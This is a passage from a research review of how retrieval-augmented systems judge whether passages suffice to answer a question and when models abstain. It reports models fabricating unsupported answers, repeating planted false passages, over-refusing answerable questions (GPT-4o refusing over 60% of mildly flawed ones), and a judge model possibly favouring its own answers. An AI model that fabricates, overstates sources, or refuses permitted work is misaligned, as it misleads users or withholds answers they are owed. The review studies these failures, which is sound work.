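- Sometimes the rater, or the model that grades the answers, is simply wrong.

They don't report how common each reason was. On the hand-labelled cases, the same three leading models were right only 10–23% of the time when the context was insufficient. The gap may exist because those questions were chosen to be hard, but a rater that often labels sufficient contexts as insufficient would also explain it. Many of the correct answers are still unsupported, and a lucky "yes" about the eclipse is also fabricated.

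These models all date from 2024. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, ran a related test on twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, the models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of 300 with sufficient evidence. Larger models weren't consistently better. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused 27.0% of those with sufficient evidence, while Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% and refused 11.7%.

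### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues decide when a system should abstain by combining the label with the model's confidence in its answer. Abstaining whenever the label is "insufficient" would lose the correct answers that models sometimes give with insufficient context.

First, FLAMe labels the context. Because FLAMe can read only short texts, the system splits the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counts the whole as sufficient if any one chunk is. (The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper defines the two labels the wrong way round, so anyone reusing it should swap them.) Next, the answering model rates its own confidence. Gemini and GPT-4o state a probability along with their answer, while Gemma uses P(True), a score based on repeated sampling. A logistic regression then combines the confidence *p* with the label *s*, which is 1 for sufficient and 0 for insufficient:

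$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 p + b_2 s)}}$$

The weights $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ come from questions where the model's answer is known to be right or wrong. The operator sets a threshold based on how many questions the system should answer, and the system abstains if *f* is below that threshold.

Suppose the weights are −2, 3 and 1 and the threshold is 0.6. An answer with a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.75 if the context is labelled sufficient and 0.52 if it isn't, so the user sees it only in the first case. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.67 even if the context is labelled insufficient, so the user sees it either way. This rule is sensible if the goal is correct answers, but a system meant to give only answers backed by its documents would need a stricter one.

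The combination raised selective accuracy by 2–10% compared with confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma when it answered only the questions with the highest scores, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions.

The label did not help for Gemma on Musique. The regression gave it a weight of zero, so the curve was the same with and without it. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy on Musique, which was 18.4% overall. Gemma correctly answered only 23% of the questions with sufficient context and 10% of the others, so most of its answers were wrong even when the label was "sufficient". Chunking may also have contributed, because a Musique question needs two to four facts, and no single chunk is sufficient if these fall into different chunks.

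The researchers also tried training Mistral 7B to abstain by replacing the answers to 20% of its training questions with "I don't know". This backfired on Musique, where the original model abstained on 11.8% of questions and got 59.4% wrong. When the replaced answers were for questions with insufficient context, the trained model abstained on 2.2% and got 74.8% wrong.

### Why the passages have to be judged together

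*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* illustrates the problem with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" and three passages:

- A: Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*.
- B: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
- C: *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

| Passages retrieved | How many mention *Parasite*? | Is any passage enough alone? | Are they enough together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | One | No | Yes |
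| A and C | Two | No | No |

Together, passages A and C don't give the director's date of birth, although both look relevant and C contains a year, the kind of answer the question asks for. A system that labels passages one at a time can't detect this. No single passage is sufficient in either row, so both sets get the same labels. Ranking by relevance is worse, because a search component may drop B, the only passage that doesn't mention the film, even though answering the question requires both A and B.

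Adding a passage can also make a sufficient set insufficient. If a fourth passage gave Bong's year of birth as 1959, the context would contradict itself and no longer be sufficient under the definition Joren and colleagues use. They treat ambiguous questions differently. If someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, they count the context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia, though a reply of "basketball" could still be about the wrong one.

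Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, propose a way to combine judgements of separate passages into a judgement of the whole set. Their method needs a proposed answer, so it runs after the model has written one. It sorts answers into three groups: supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. Suppose the proposed answer is "1969". The method has four steps:

1. A small language model compares each claim in the answer with each passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither.
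2. The system summarises these probabilities. It records whether some passage supports each claim, the strongest support and strongest refutation, the average neutral score, and how much the passages disagree or conflict. It can also include how uncertain the search component was.
3. A logistic regression turns the summary into a probability for each of the three groups.
4. The system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the probability of "supported". It gives the answer only if "supported" is the most likely group and the result is above a threshold.

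The simpler alternatives keep only the highest or the average support score, and the *Parasite* question shows how both can fail. Suppose the system retrieves five passages, and the support score is 0.7 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for any other passage. With A and B in the set, the highest score is 0.9 and the average is 0.38. If an unrelated passage replaces B, the highest score is 0.7 and the average is 0.22. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would accept the answer in both cases if it used the highest score, and reject it in both if it used the average. A contradictory passage would not lower the highest support score, whereas SURE-RAG would also record a strong refutation.

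Qiu and colleagues tested this on 4,026 examples that they built from HotpotQA. Some had all the necessary passages, some had a missing step, some had only related or irrelevant passages, and some had an altered answer that the passages contradicted. The scores below are averages of the F1 for the three groups:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any passage | 0.595 |
| Average over passages | 0.652 |
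| GPT-4o as a judge model, on 438 of the examples | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without search scores | 0.837 |
| One small model that reads all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

SURE-RAG beats the small model that reads all the passages together only when it uses search scores that are an artifact of how the researchers built the benchmark. When they replaced these with scores from BM25, a standard keyword search method, SURE-RAG scored 0.835, slightly worse than with no search scores. A stripped-down version that only pools the passage scores reached 0.838. Removing the measures of conflict, disagreement or claim coverage one at a time changed the full system's score by about one point at most. So there is good evidence that looking at the whole set of passages helps, but not that SURE-RAG's particular measures of conflict and missing steps do.

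The method also transferred poorly to HaluBench, a set of more natural answers labelled as safe or unsafe. There, its F1 for unsafe answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. Results from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking competition, suggest similar trouble outside controlled tests. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the competition's second round scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

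SURE-RAG can signal that something is missing but doesn't identify it. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which is for systems that search several times, prompts a judge model to decide whether the whole context is enough and, if not, to identify which links in the chain are missing. With passages A and C, a correct reply would be that Bong Joon-ho's date of birth is missing, and the system could then search for it. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) applies a similar idea to open-ended questions. In one example, the question is whether Hilton will expand its NoMad hotels abroad as quickly as it expanded two other brands, and the context covers only the purchase of NoMad. The method generates several descriptions of what is missing and keeps what they have in common, which here includes the timelines of the other two brands. A competing method, which starts by trying to answer the question,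 produced a plausible reply and did not detect the gap.

### Shortcuts in the tests, and a cheaper rater

Researchers usually create insufficient contexts by removing or replacing passages, which can leave clues unrelated to sufficiency. Chen and colleagues measured how strong these clues are. They matched sufficient cases with insufficient ones and calculated how often a method scored the sufficient case higher, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5.

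On SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the insufficient cases used unrelated questions, but only 0.573 when people had written unanswerable questions about the passage. On the IIRC dataset, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. Qiu and colleagues met the same problem in a pilot with scientific claims, where a method based only on word overlap scored about 40% higher than SURE-RAG, and they kept the pilot only as a warning. A high score on a sufficiency benchmark therefore means little unless the researchers have also tested such shortcuts.

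Chen and colleagues then built RINSE, a rater that runs on one graphics processor in about 37 milliseconds. It adds three equally weighted scores. The first measures whether each part of the question has a match somewhere in the passages. In the *Parasite* example, the word "born" would have no match in A or C. The second measures whether any passage contains a possible answer. The third comes from the internal state of a small language model that has processed up to five passages together.

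| Method | Average over six question sets | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 |
| Joren and colleagues' prompt on GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.676 |
| Self-RAG, an earlier method that grades each passage | 0.746 | 0.644 |
| Joren and colleagues' prompt on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.540 | 0.514 |

The second row is a later test of the original rater on a much newer model. For yes-or-no labels, the matched-pair score equals the average accuracy on sufficient and insufficient cases:

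$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of sufficient cases labelled sufficient} - \text{share of insufficient cases labelled sufficient})$$

The result of 0.784 can therefore be compared with the 93% that Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved on the hand-labelled cases, and it is much lower. GPT-6 Luna is unlikely to be less capable at this task than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new cases include many near misses, and most of their labels come from how the researchers built each case, so the labels may sometimes differ from what a person would conclude after reading it. Either way, 93% is too optimistic as a general estimate of how well the prompt works.

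The results on NeoQA, one of the six sets, are the clearest reason to judge the evidence before the answer. Its news events are invented, so no model can know the answers from training. Four methods that relied on a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. On passages from real search components, RINSE averaged 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna 0.800.

The gains were smaller when RINSE was used to decide whether the twelve open models should answer. They answered fewer of the cases with insufficient evidence (51.1%, down from 63.6%), but also fewer of the cases with sufficient evidence (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

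## Experiments on whether models decline when evidence is missing, partial or misleading

A system can do without a separate rater and tell the answering model itself to abstain when the passages don't settle the question. Setiawan tested how well small models follow such an instruction by keeping each question fixed and changing only the passages. The test uses 500 questions from Natural Questions, most of which ask for a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA, which usually require linking two facts. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

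- In the supportive version, all five passages contain evidence for the answer, with some repeated to fill the slots.
- In the degraded version, three passages contain evidence and two are search results without the answer.
- In the missing version, all five are search results without the answer.
- In the misleading version, one passage supports a wrong answer, as in the Anne Archer example, and the other four contain no answer.

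A model should answer in the supportive and degraded versions and abstain in the other two. The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each had to fill in a form with a decision ("answer" or "abstain"), an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the three models and both question sets:

| Policy | Answered when evidence is missing | Answered when evidence is misleading | Correct answers withheld when evidence is supportive |
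|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 6.2% | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Also abstain if the context is not enough | 0.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Also reason step by step first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Compare the answer with the model's memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Compare the passages with the model's memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The last column covers only questions that the model gets right under the second policy, so that row is zero by definition.

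When the evidence was missing, models instructed to abstain each answered at most 1.0% of the questions in either set. When one fluent passage supported a wrong answer, models given the same instruction still answered between 13.6% (Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions) of the questions. Every model had a lower answer rate on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a chain often breaks its link to the others, and that a model may detect the break.

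Of the answers given to misleading passages under this instruction, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Repeating the error is consistent with the instruction, since the altered passage supports it. As Setiawan concludes, such prompts test whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. The remaining third matched neither the planted error nor the correct answer, which makes them harder to justify.

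### Checking against what the model remembers

The last two policies in the table use the model's parametric knowledge as a second source. The model first answers from the passages, with the instruction to abstain. It then answers the same question with no passages. If it abstains the second time or gives a confidence below 50, the system keeps the first result. If it is more confident than that, the two policies proceed differently:

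- The answer comparison keeps the first answer only if its wording closely matches the remembered one, and otherwise abstains.
- The passage comparison gives an entailment model each passage along with the claim that the remembered answer is correct. It abstains if any passage contradicts that claim.

If the model confidently remembers that Tami Lynn sang the song, both policies should reject the passage that names Anne Archer. But if it confidently remembers a different, wrong singer, both would also reject the original passage, which is correct. This is probably common, because the models answered only 12.0% of the questions in the misleading test correctly without passages, and it would explain much of the loss of correct answers in the table's last column. In the degraded version, which is closer to what a search component returns, the answer comparison withheld 55.7% of the answers the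 model could get right, and the passage comparison withheld 51.4%.

Neither policy helps if the model cannot answer without passages. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of HotpotQA questions without passages, so the answer comparison only lowered its answer rate on misleading passages from 13.6% to 13.0%. The policies also fail when the model's answer from memory is the same wrong answer that the altered passage supports. Setiawan offers them as diagnostic baselines and advises against deploying them.

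The 41.6% figure may not apply to larger models, which Setiawan did not test. An automatic procedure made the edits and found a clean one for only 532 of the 1,000 questions. Of the 200 edits Setiawan checked by hand, 26 made no sense; one produced a passage about a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery. Excluding those 26 from the checked sample did not weaken the effect. Real misleading pages may be more persuasive than a passage with a swapped name, but a real search may also return a page that contradicts them.

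### How much the prompt matters

Mohammadi tested partial evidence with 30 three-part questions, where the reference material covers one, two or all three parts. A sentence was then added to the prompt, beginning "Answer only from the reference material above", with an instruction to point out any part the material does not cover. This reduced unsupported claims on uncovered parts from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude answered no fewer of the covered parts than before, but the share that Llama failed to answer rose from 1% to 7%.

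Setiawan also tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of three models in that study, and it answered under 4% of questions with missing evidence even without an instruction to abstain. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Setiawan's simplest prompt already restricts the model to the context, and the response form includes "abstain" as an option. Mohammadi's default prompt only tells the model that it is an advisory assistant and that the material is its reference. The questions differ too, since Mohammadi's partial material is designed to encourage a wrong inference. Still, a model's fabrication rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

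Older models were less reliable at following instructions to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three OpenAI models 100 questions with no context and counted any answer as a failure. None abstained by default. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62.

Differences between models remain large in conversations with several turns. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that, in a competition on such conversations, Claude 4.5 Haiku admitted that it did not know in 79.4% of cases with no evidence, while Qwen2.5-32B did so in 23.7%. Rather than leave the decision to the models, the team returned a fixed refusal whenever the search found nothing. That rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't help when the search returns on-topic text that lacks the answer.

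### Overstated answers and the choice of judge

Once Mohammadi's models had the instruction, most of their remaining faults were answers that claimed more than the source did. Where the source said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered with a flat "no". Another answer stated that explicit consent was necessary for handling data, although the source gave consent or a contract only as examples of a lawful basis. A reader would find these errors harder to notice than an invented fee, because the source does discuss the point.

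It is also hard for a judge model to notice. Mohammadi first used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same answers:

| Haiku judge → Sonnet judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, default | Llama 3.1 8B, default | Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% → 56% | 26% → 41% | 2% → 17% | 8% → 19% |
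| Uncovered parts with a claim | 71% → 85% | 90% → 93% | 0% → 2% | 6% → 9% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% → 30% | 44% → 32% | 99% → 90% | 87% → 81% |

The instruction has an effect with either judge, but Claude's lead over Llama appears only with the Haiku judge. Under the default prompt, the Haiku judge scored Claude 10 percentage points higher than Llama on parts handled correctly, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19. The Sonnet judge scored it 2 points lower, with an interval from 11 lower to 8 higher. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own answers, since the correction was larger for them, but the two models also write differently, and the data can't separate these explanations.

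Mohammadi also labelled 30 parts of the instructed answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. He agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22, though on a second reading he found that some of the disagreements were his own mistakes. The instruction clearly reduces invented additions, but these disagreements leave the remaining rate of overstatement uncertain. The study is a pilot, with 30 cases, all by one author, and one person labelling.

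RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automatic measure, did worse. It scores an answer by the share of its statements that the context supports, and it counts statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. As a result, it marked down all twenty answers that Mohammadi gave it, including five he considered faultless. A system that uses it to compare prompts could penalise the prompt that gets the model to abstain properly.

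### Evidence that is close but not enough

An instruction to abstain works less well when the source mentions something close to the answer. *CLADE* asks, for example, which disease lovastatin treats, and provides a page that mentions only hyperlipidemia when the specific answer is familial hyperlipidemia. The models choose from five diseases or "Not enough information to tell", and in the main comparison all the wrong diseases are closely related to the right one. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its family, but on 55.3% when it named the family. After an adjustment for how hard the questions were without a page, the drop in abstention averaged 13.8 percentage points across three models, and about half of the extra answers were wrong.

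The researchers also edited pages that did name the disease, so that the question stayed the same. Models abstained 17.4 points less often when the disease was replaced with its family name than when the sentences mentioning it were deleted. The vague evidence itself therefore causes some of the guessing. Telling the model to abstain when the page gives only a broad category did not stop the guessing, and neither did moving to a 14-billion-parameter model. The multiple-choice format may contribute, because when the researchers removed the options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the family.

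A test of larger models points the same way. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, altered answerable questions and their passages to introduce six kinds of flaw:

- ambiguity
- contradiction
- missing information
- a false assumption in the question
- the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion that facts can't settle

Each flaw comes in three strengths. A competent model should answer despite the mildest and refuse at the other two. More than thirty model variants had to either answer or return a code identifying the flaw. Missing information was the easiest flaw to identify. It was close to impossible for them to identify the wrong level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries.

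Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single documents, refusing with the correct code in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, its rate was 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. The models declined to answer more often than these figures suggest, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals on single documents, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The questions it wrongly refused all contained a mild flaw, so the 60% figure does not describe its behaviour on ordinary questions. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (the correlation was −0.78).

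### Reasoning, repeated searches and newer models

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which they had been trained. For one of the two, raising the limit on reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy on answerable problems, while abstention stayed level or fell. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

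All 20 models date from early 2025 or before. The benchmark covers much more than thin evidence, including moral dilemmas and questions that no one can answer. Unlike Mohammadi's rules, it counts a caveat as abstention. Its judge model agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 more recent models on facts too new to appear in either their training data or the documents. The questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the documents are pages from its wiki as of 31 March 2025. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour gives. Developers added this item after that date, and the correct answer is four. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context listed only other materials and did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without any documents, invented a figure of eight. Qwen3 32B said that the item did not exist and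 so gave zero points. The benchmark counts that reply as a separate type of error, called premise denial, because an item missing from old documents may well exist today.

The benchmark has 300 questions that the wiki pages don't answer and 700 that they do. Thakur and colleagues ran models with reasoning on, off or in both modes, for a total of 40 configurations. A single search raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of them compared with no search. In tests by Joren and colleagues, adding context instead made models abstain less, but many of those contexts contained the answer.

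Correct abstention fell again in 30 of the 40 configurations when the model could search up to twice more after judging the passages insufficient. The extra searches brought more unsupported replies, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Without any search, turning on reasoning reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, mostly because they denied the question's premise instead. With a search, the effect of reasoning varied by model. Neither model size nor release date was significantly related to abstention.

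Earlier turns in a conversation also affect how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. A user message insisting on a claim raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points, but the message also asked the model to confirm the claim. Since "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining, the rise may not reflect pressure from the user.

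In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed evidence more sparingly than most benchmarks do. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which ask solvers to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. For each puzzle, they made one version with a random example deleted and another without the example whose words the most questions depended on. In a puzzle on Pali, for instance, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require. They instructed the models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer.

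The deletion led GPT-5.4 to abstain on none of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Claude's abstentions split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they didn't depend on how badly the puzzle was damaged. The count is by puzzle, so it may miss cases where a model wrote "N/A" for only the damaged question. Some questions labelled unsolvable may be solvable, because the method treats whole words as units and a solver can sometimes build a missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. Gemini scored higher on seven altered puzzles that it had judged unsolvable. Majmudar and Filatova mention memory of the published puzzles as one possible reason.

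*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) offers a rough comparison for the newest models. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions in Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by about 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Abstention in this test depended far more on a model's general caution than on whether a right answer was available. Because the test removes an answer option rather than a source, it can't show how these models respond when the context they are given is thin.

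### Training models to abstain

Training can change a model's behavior without an instruction in every prompt. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) starts from the observation that reasoning models often identify a gap in a problem and answer anyway. Qwen3-4B gave unsupported answers to 42.7% of the unanswerable problems where its reasoning had explicitly identified the gap.

Their method trains a model to behave as it would if someone had told it to abstain. They use a single problem, about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, which gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. The model writes 32 responses without an instruction. A frozen copy of the original model, which does have the instruction, then supplies its own probabilities for each next token in those responses. Training reduces the average gap

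$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where *x* is the problem, *I* the instruction, *y* a response of *T* tokens, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the frozen copy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model goes through ten such rounds and never sees a correct answer.

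Li and Gu tested the result on 744 problems in mathematics, history and science, of which 404 lacked necessary information:

| Answerable solved / unanswerable declined | No instruction | With instruction | After training, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.7% / 53.5% | 82.6% / 69.6% | 83.8% / 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.6% / 47.0% | 90.3% / 74.8% | 87.1% / 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% / 47.8% | 90.0% / 78.7% | 89.1% / 85.9% |

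For Qwen3-4B, training led to about 158 more correct refusals and 12 fewer correct solutions. When the model recognised that information was missing, it still answered 4.5% of the time, down from 42.7% before training. Restoring the missing sentence to the payphone problem removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on that information being missing.

How much training helped depended on the problem used. Training on the payphone problem gave an overall score of 86.6%, clearly better than the 81.9% from simply adding the instruction. Four other problems, which Li and Gu picked from the top and middle of their own ranking, gave 81.7% to 83.9%, about the same as the instruction. Two problems from the bottom of the ranking gave 68.4% and 66.7%, no real improvement on the untrained model's 66.9%. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, even training on the payphone problem did worse than the instruction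 (73.1% against 75.5%).

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead change the reward. A correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and abstaining an amount *r* in between. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above *r*, the same rule that Kalai and colleagues obtain by penalising errors. But ordinary reinforcement learning can end with a model that always abstains. It learns by comparing sampled responses, and once nearly all of them abstain, there is almost nothing left to compare. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

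$$(1-r)\log p_{\text{right}} + r\log(1-p_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to a given problem. The first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, which pushes the model to keep trying.

This also means that the model shouldn't give up completely on hard problems. Suppose an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. If *p* is at least *r*, the formula is highest when the model always answers. If *p* is lower than *r*, the formula is highest when the model attempts the problem a fraction $(1-r)/(1-p)$ of the time. With *r* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.1, the model would attempt the problem 22% of the time and answer wrongly 20% of the time overall.

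Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with several values of *r*, each paired with a phrase such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of the answers had been correct, so the model lost at least one correct answer in seven. The caution carried over to AbstentionBench, where the average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at *r* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *r* = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.590.

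Neither training method addresses misleading sources. Li and Gu's method can only teach a model to do what it already does when instructed, and Setiawan's instructed models still answered from the altered passages. Arora and colleagues reward correct answers to mathematics problems, which does not train a model to question a document.

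## Confidence scores when retrieval is reduced

A system can withhold answers with low confidence scores instead of instructing the model to decide when to abstain. Three such scores can be computed with only the answering model and a single answer.

The first kind of score uses token probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.648 and the perplexity is $0.648^{-1/3}$, or about 1.16. If the middle token's probability is 0.05 instead, the product is 0.0405 and the perplexity is about 2.91. Certainty would give a perplexity of 1, and a choice among three equally likely tokens at every step would give 3. One low-probability token raises the perplexity less in a long answer. With 29 tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.05, the perplexity is about 1.22, so some detectors also use the lowest token probability.

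To compute the second score, P(True), a system shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". With 0.6 for "True" and 0.2 for "False", P(True) is 0.75. (The version that Joren and colleagues used also relies on repeated sampling.)

The third is stated confidence. The model writes a number from 0 to 100 next to its answer, or hedges with words such as "probably". Of the three, only this one works with a chatbot that doesn't reveal its token probabilities.

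### Perplexity with one passage and with two

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari measured how well perplexity detects unsupported answers as the number of passages changes. They tested eight model-dataset pairs, using four open models with up to 14 billion parameters and questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD.

Their first test used planted errors. A model either answered normally or followed an instruction to make one small unsupported change, such as a different date, a false link between two retrieved facts or a plausible extra detail. A judge model confirmed that the changed answers were unsupported. The researchers matched the two groups by word count so a detector could not succeed just by flagging longer answers. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530, while perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91 across the eight pairs.

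This setup probably favours perplexity. A model writes the supported answers by default. The planted errors exist only because of an instruction that the scoring prompt leaves out, so the model would tend to give them a low probability.

In the second test, the errors arose naturally. The models received only the top-ranked passage, and two judge models labelled the answers. The table shows the two pairs that the paper highlights, with results for more passages:

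| Passages | Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA: AUROC | Unsupported, of 100 | Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD: AUROC | Unsupported, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 71 | 0.200 | 93 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 30 | 0.757 | 43 |
| 3 | 0.790 | 32 | 0.759 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 26 | 0.827 | 48 |

With one passage, perplexity ranked most unsupported answers as safer than supported ones in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. Ansari and Agrahari chose these two pairs from the five they tested with one passage because they were prone to reversal, so the results show that a reversal can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The samples are also small. Qwen gave only 7 supported answers, so its AUROC depends entirely on where those 7 rank, and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.40. Gemma's runs from 0.18 to 0.40. Both intervals lie below 0.5, but they are weaker evidence of reversal than they appear because they don't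 account for how the pairs were chosen.

The researchers found two recurring patterns in the answers. In one, the model supplied missing information from its parametric knowledge, where a high probability doesn't indicate that the passage supports the answer. In the other, the model explicitly abstained but repeated names from the question that weren't in the passage. Repeated names are easy to predict, so these answers had low perplexity, but the judges had counted them as unsupported. Some of the reversal may therefore come from harmless abstentions.

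The recovery with a second passage is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the one-passage answers come from a separate run. Unsupported answers fell from 93 to 43 for Qwen, so the two runs differ in much more than how similar answers were ranked. Some model-dataset pairs also did not do well with more evidence. Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA scored 0.634 with two passages and 0.620 with four. Over repeated random samples with one passage, perplexity did worse when a larger share of the answers was unsupported (rank correlation −0.805). AUROC does not depend directly on that share, so poor retrieval probably causes both.

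The least artificial test used 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth. On these, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584, ranging from 0.515 with Gemma as the scoring model to 0.615 with Qwen. Average token probability did better, at 0.632. Other models had written the answers, so the scores measure how predictable a text is to a model that didn't write it. Such scores may be harder to use than a model's scores for its own answers. Even so, 0.584 is a better guide than 0.81–0.91 to how well perplexity would work on ordinary answers.

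Ansari and Agrahari also combined perplexity with two other token scores and "semantic drift", the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the passages. On the planted errors, the combination hardly changed the ranking but halved the calibration error, from 0.072 to 0.035. On RAGTruth, it raised the average AUROC to 0.643.

In every pair, some threshold reached at least 95% precision on the planted errors. With perplexity alone, such a threshold typically caught 37% of the unsupported answers. If half the answers in those sets were unsupported, it also flagged about 2% of the supported ones. In a product where only 5% of answers are unsupported, about half of the answers flagged at the same threshold would actually be supported.

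### A study with a correlation of 0.85

*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger result for a related score, entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one possible next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69 and an even split among six gives 1.79. Across 2,000 answers, the average entropy over the first 30 tokens had a correlation of 0.85 with hallucination. Of the answers with an average entropy below 0.6, 94% had support in the passages, while 72% of those above 1.8 were hallucinated.

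If the entropy score is above 1.2, the system discards the answer and gives the whole document collection to a long-context model, which can read very long texts. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, the system answered 56.9% of the questions correctly. Sending every question to the long-context model gave 58.4%, and using only the retrieved passages gave 41.2%.

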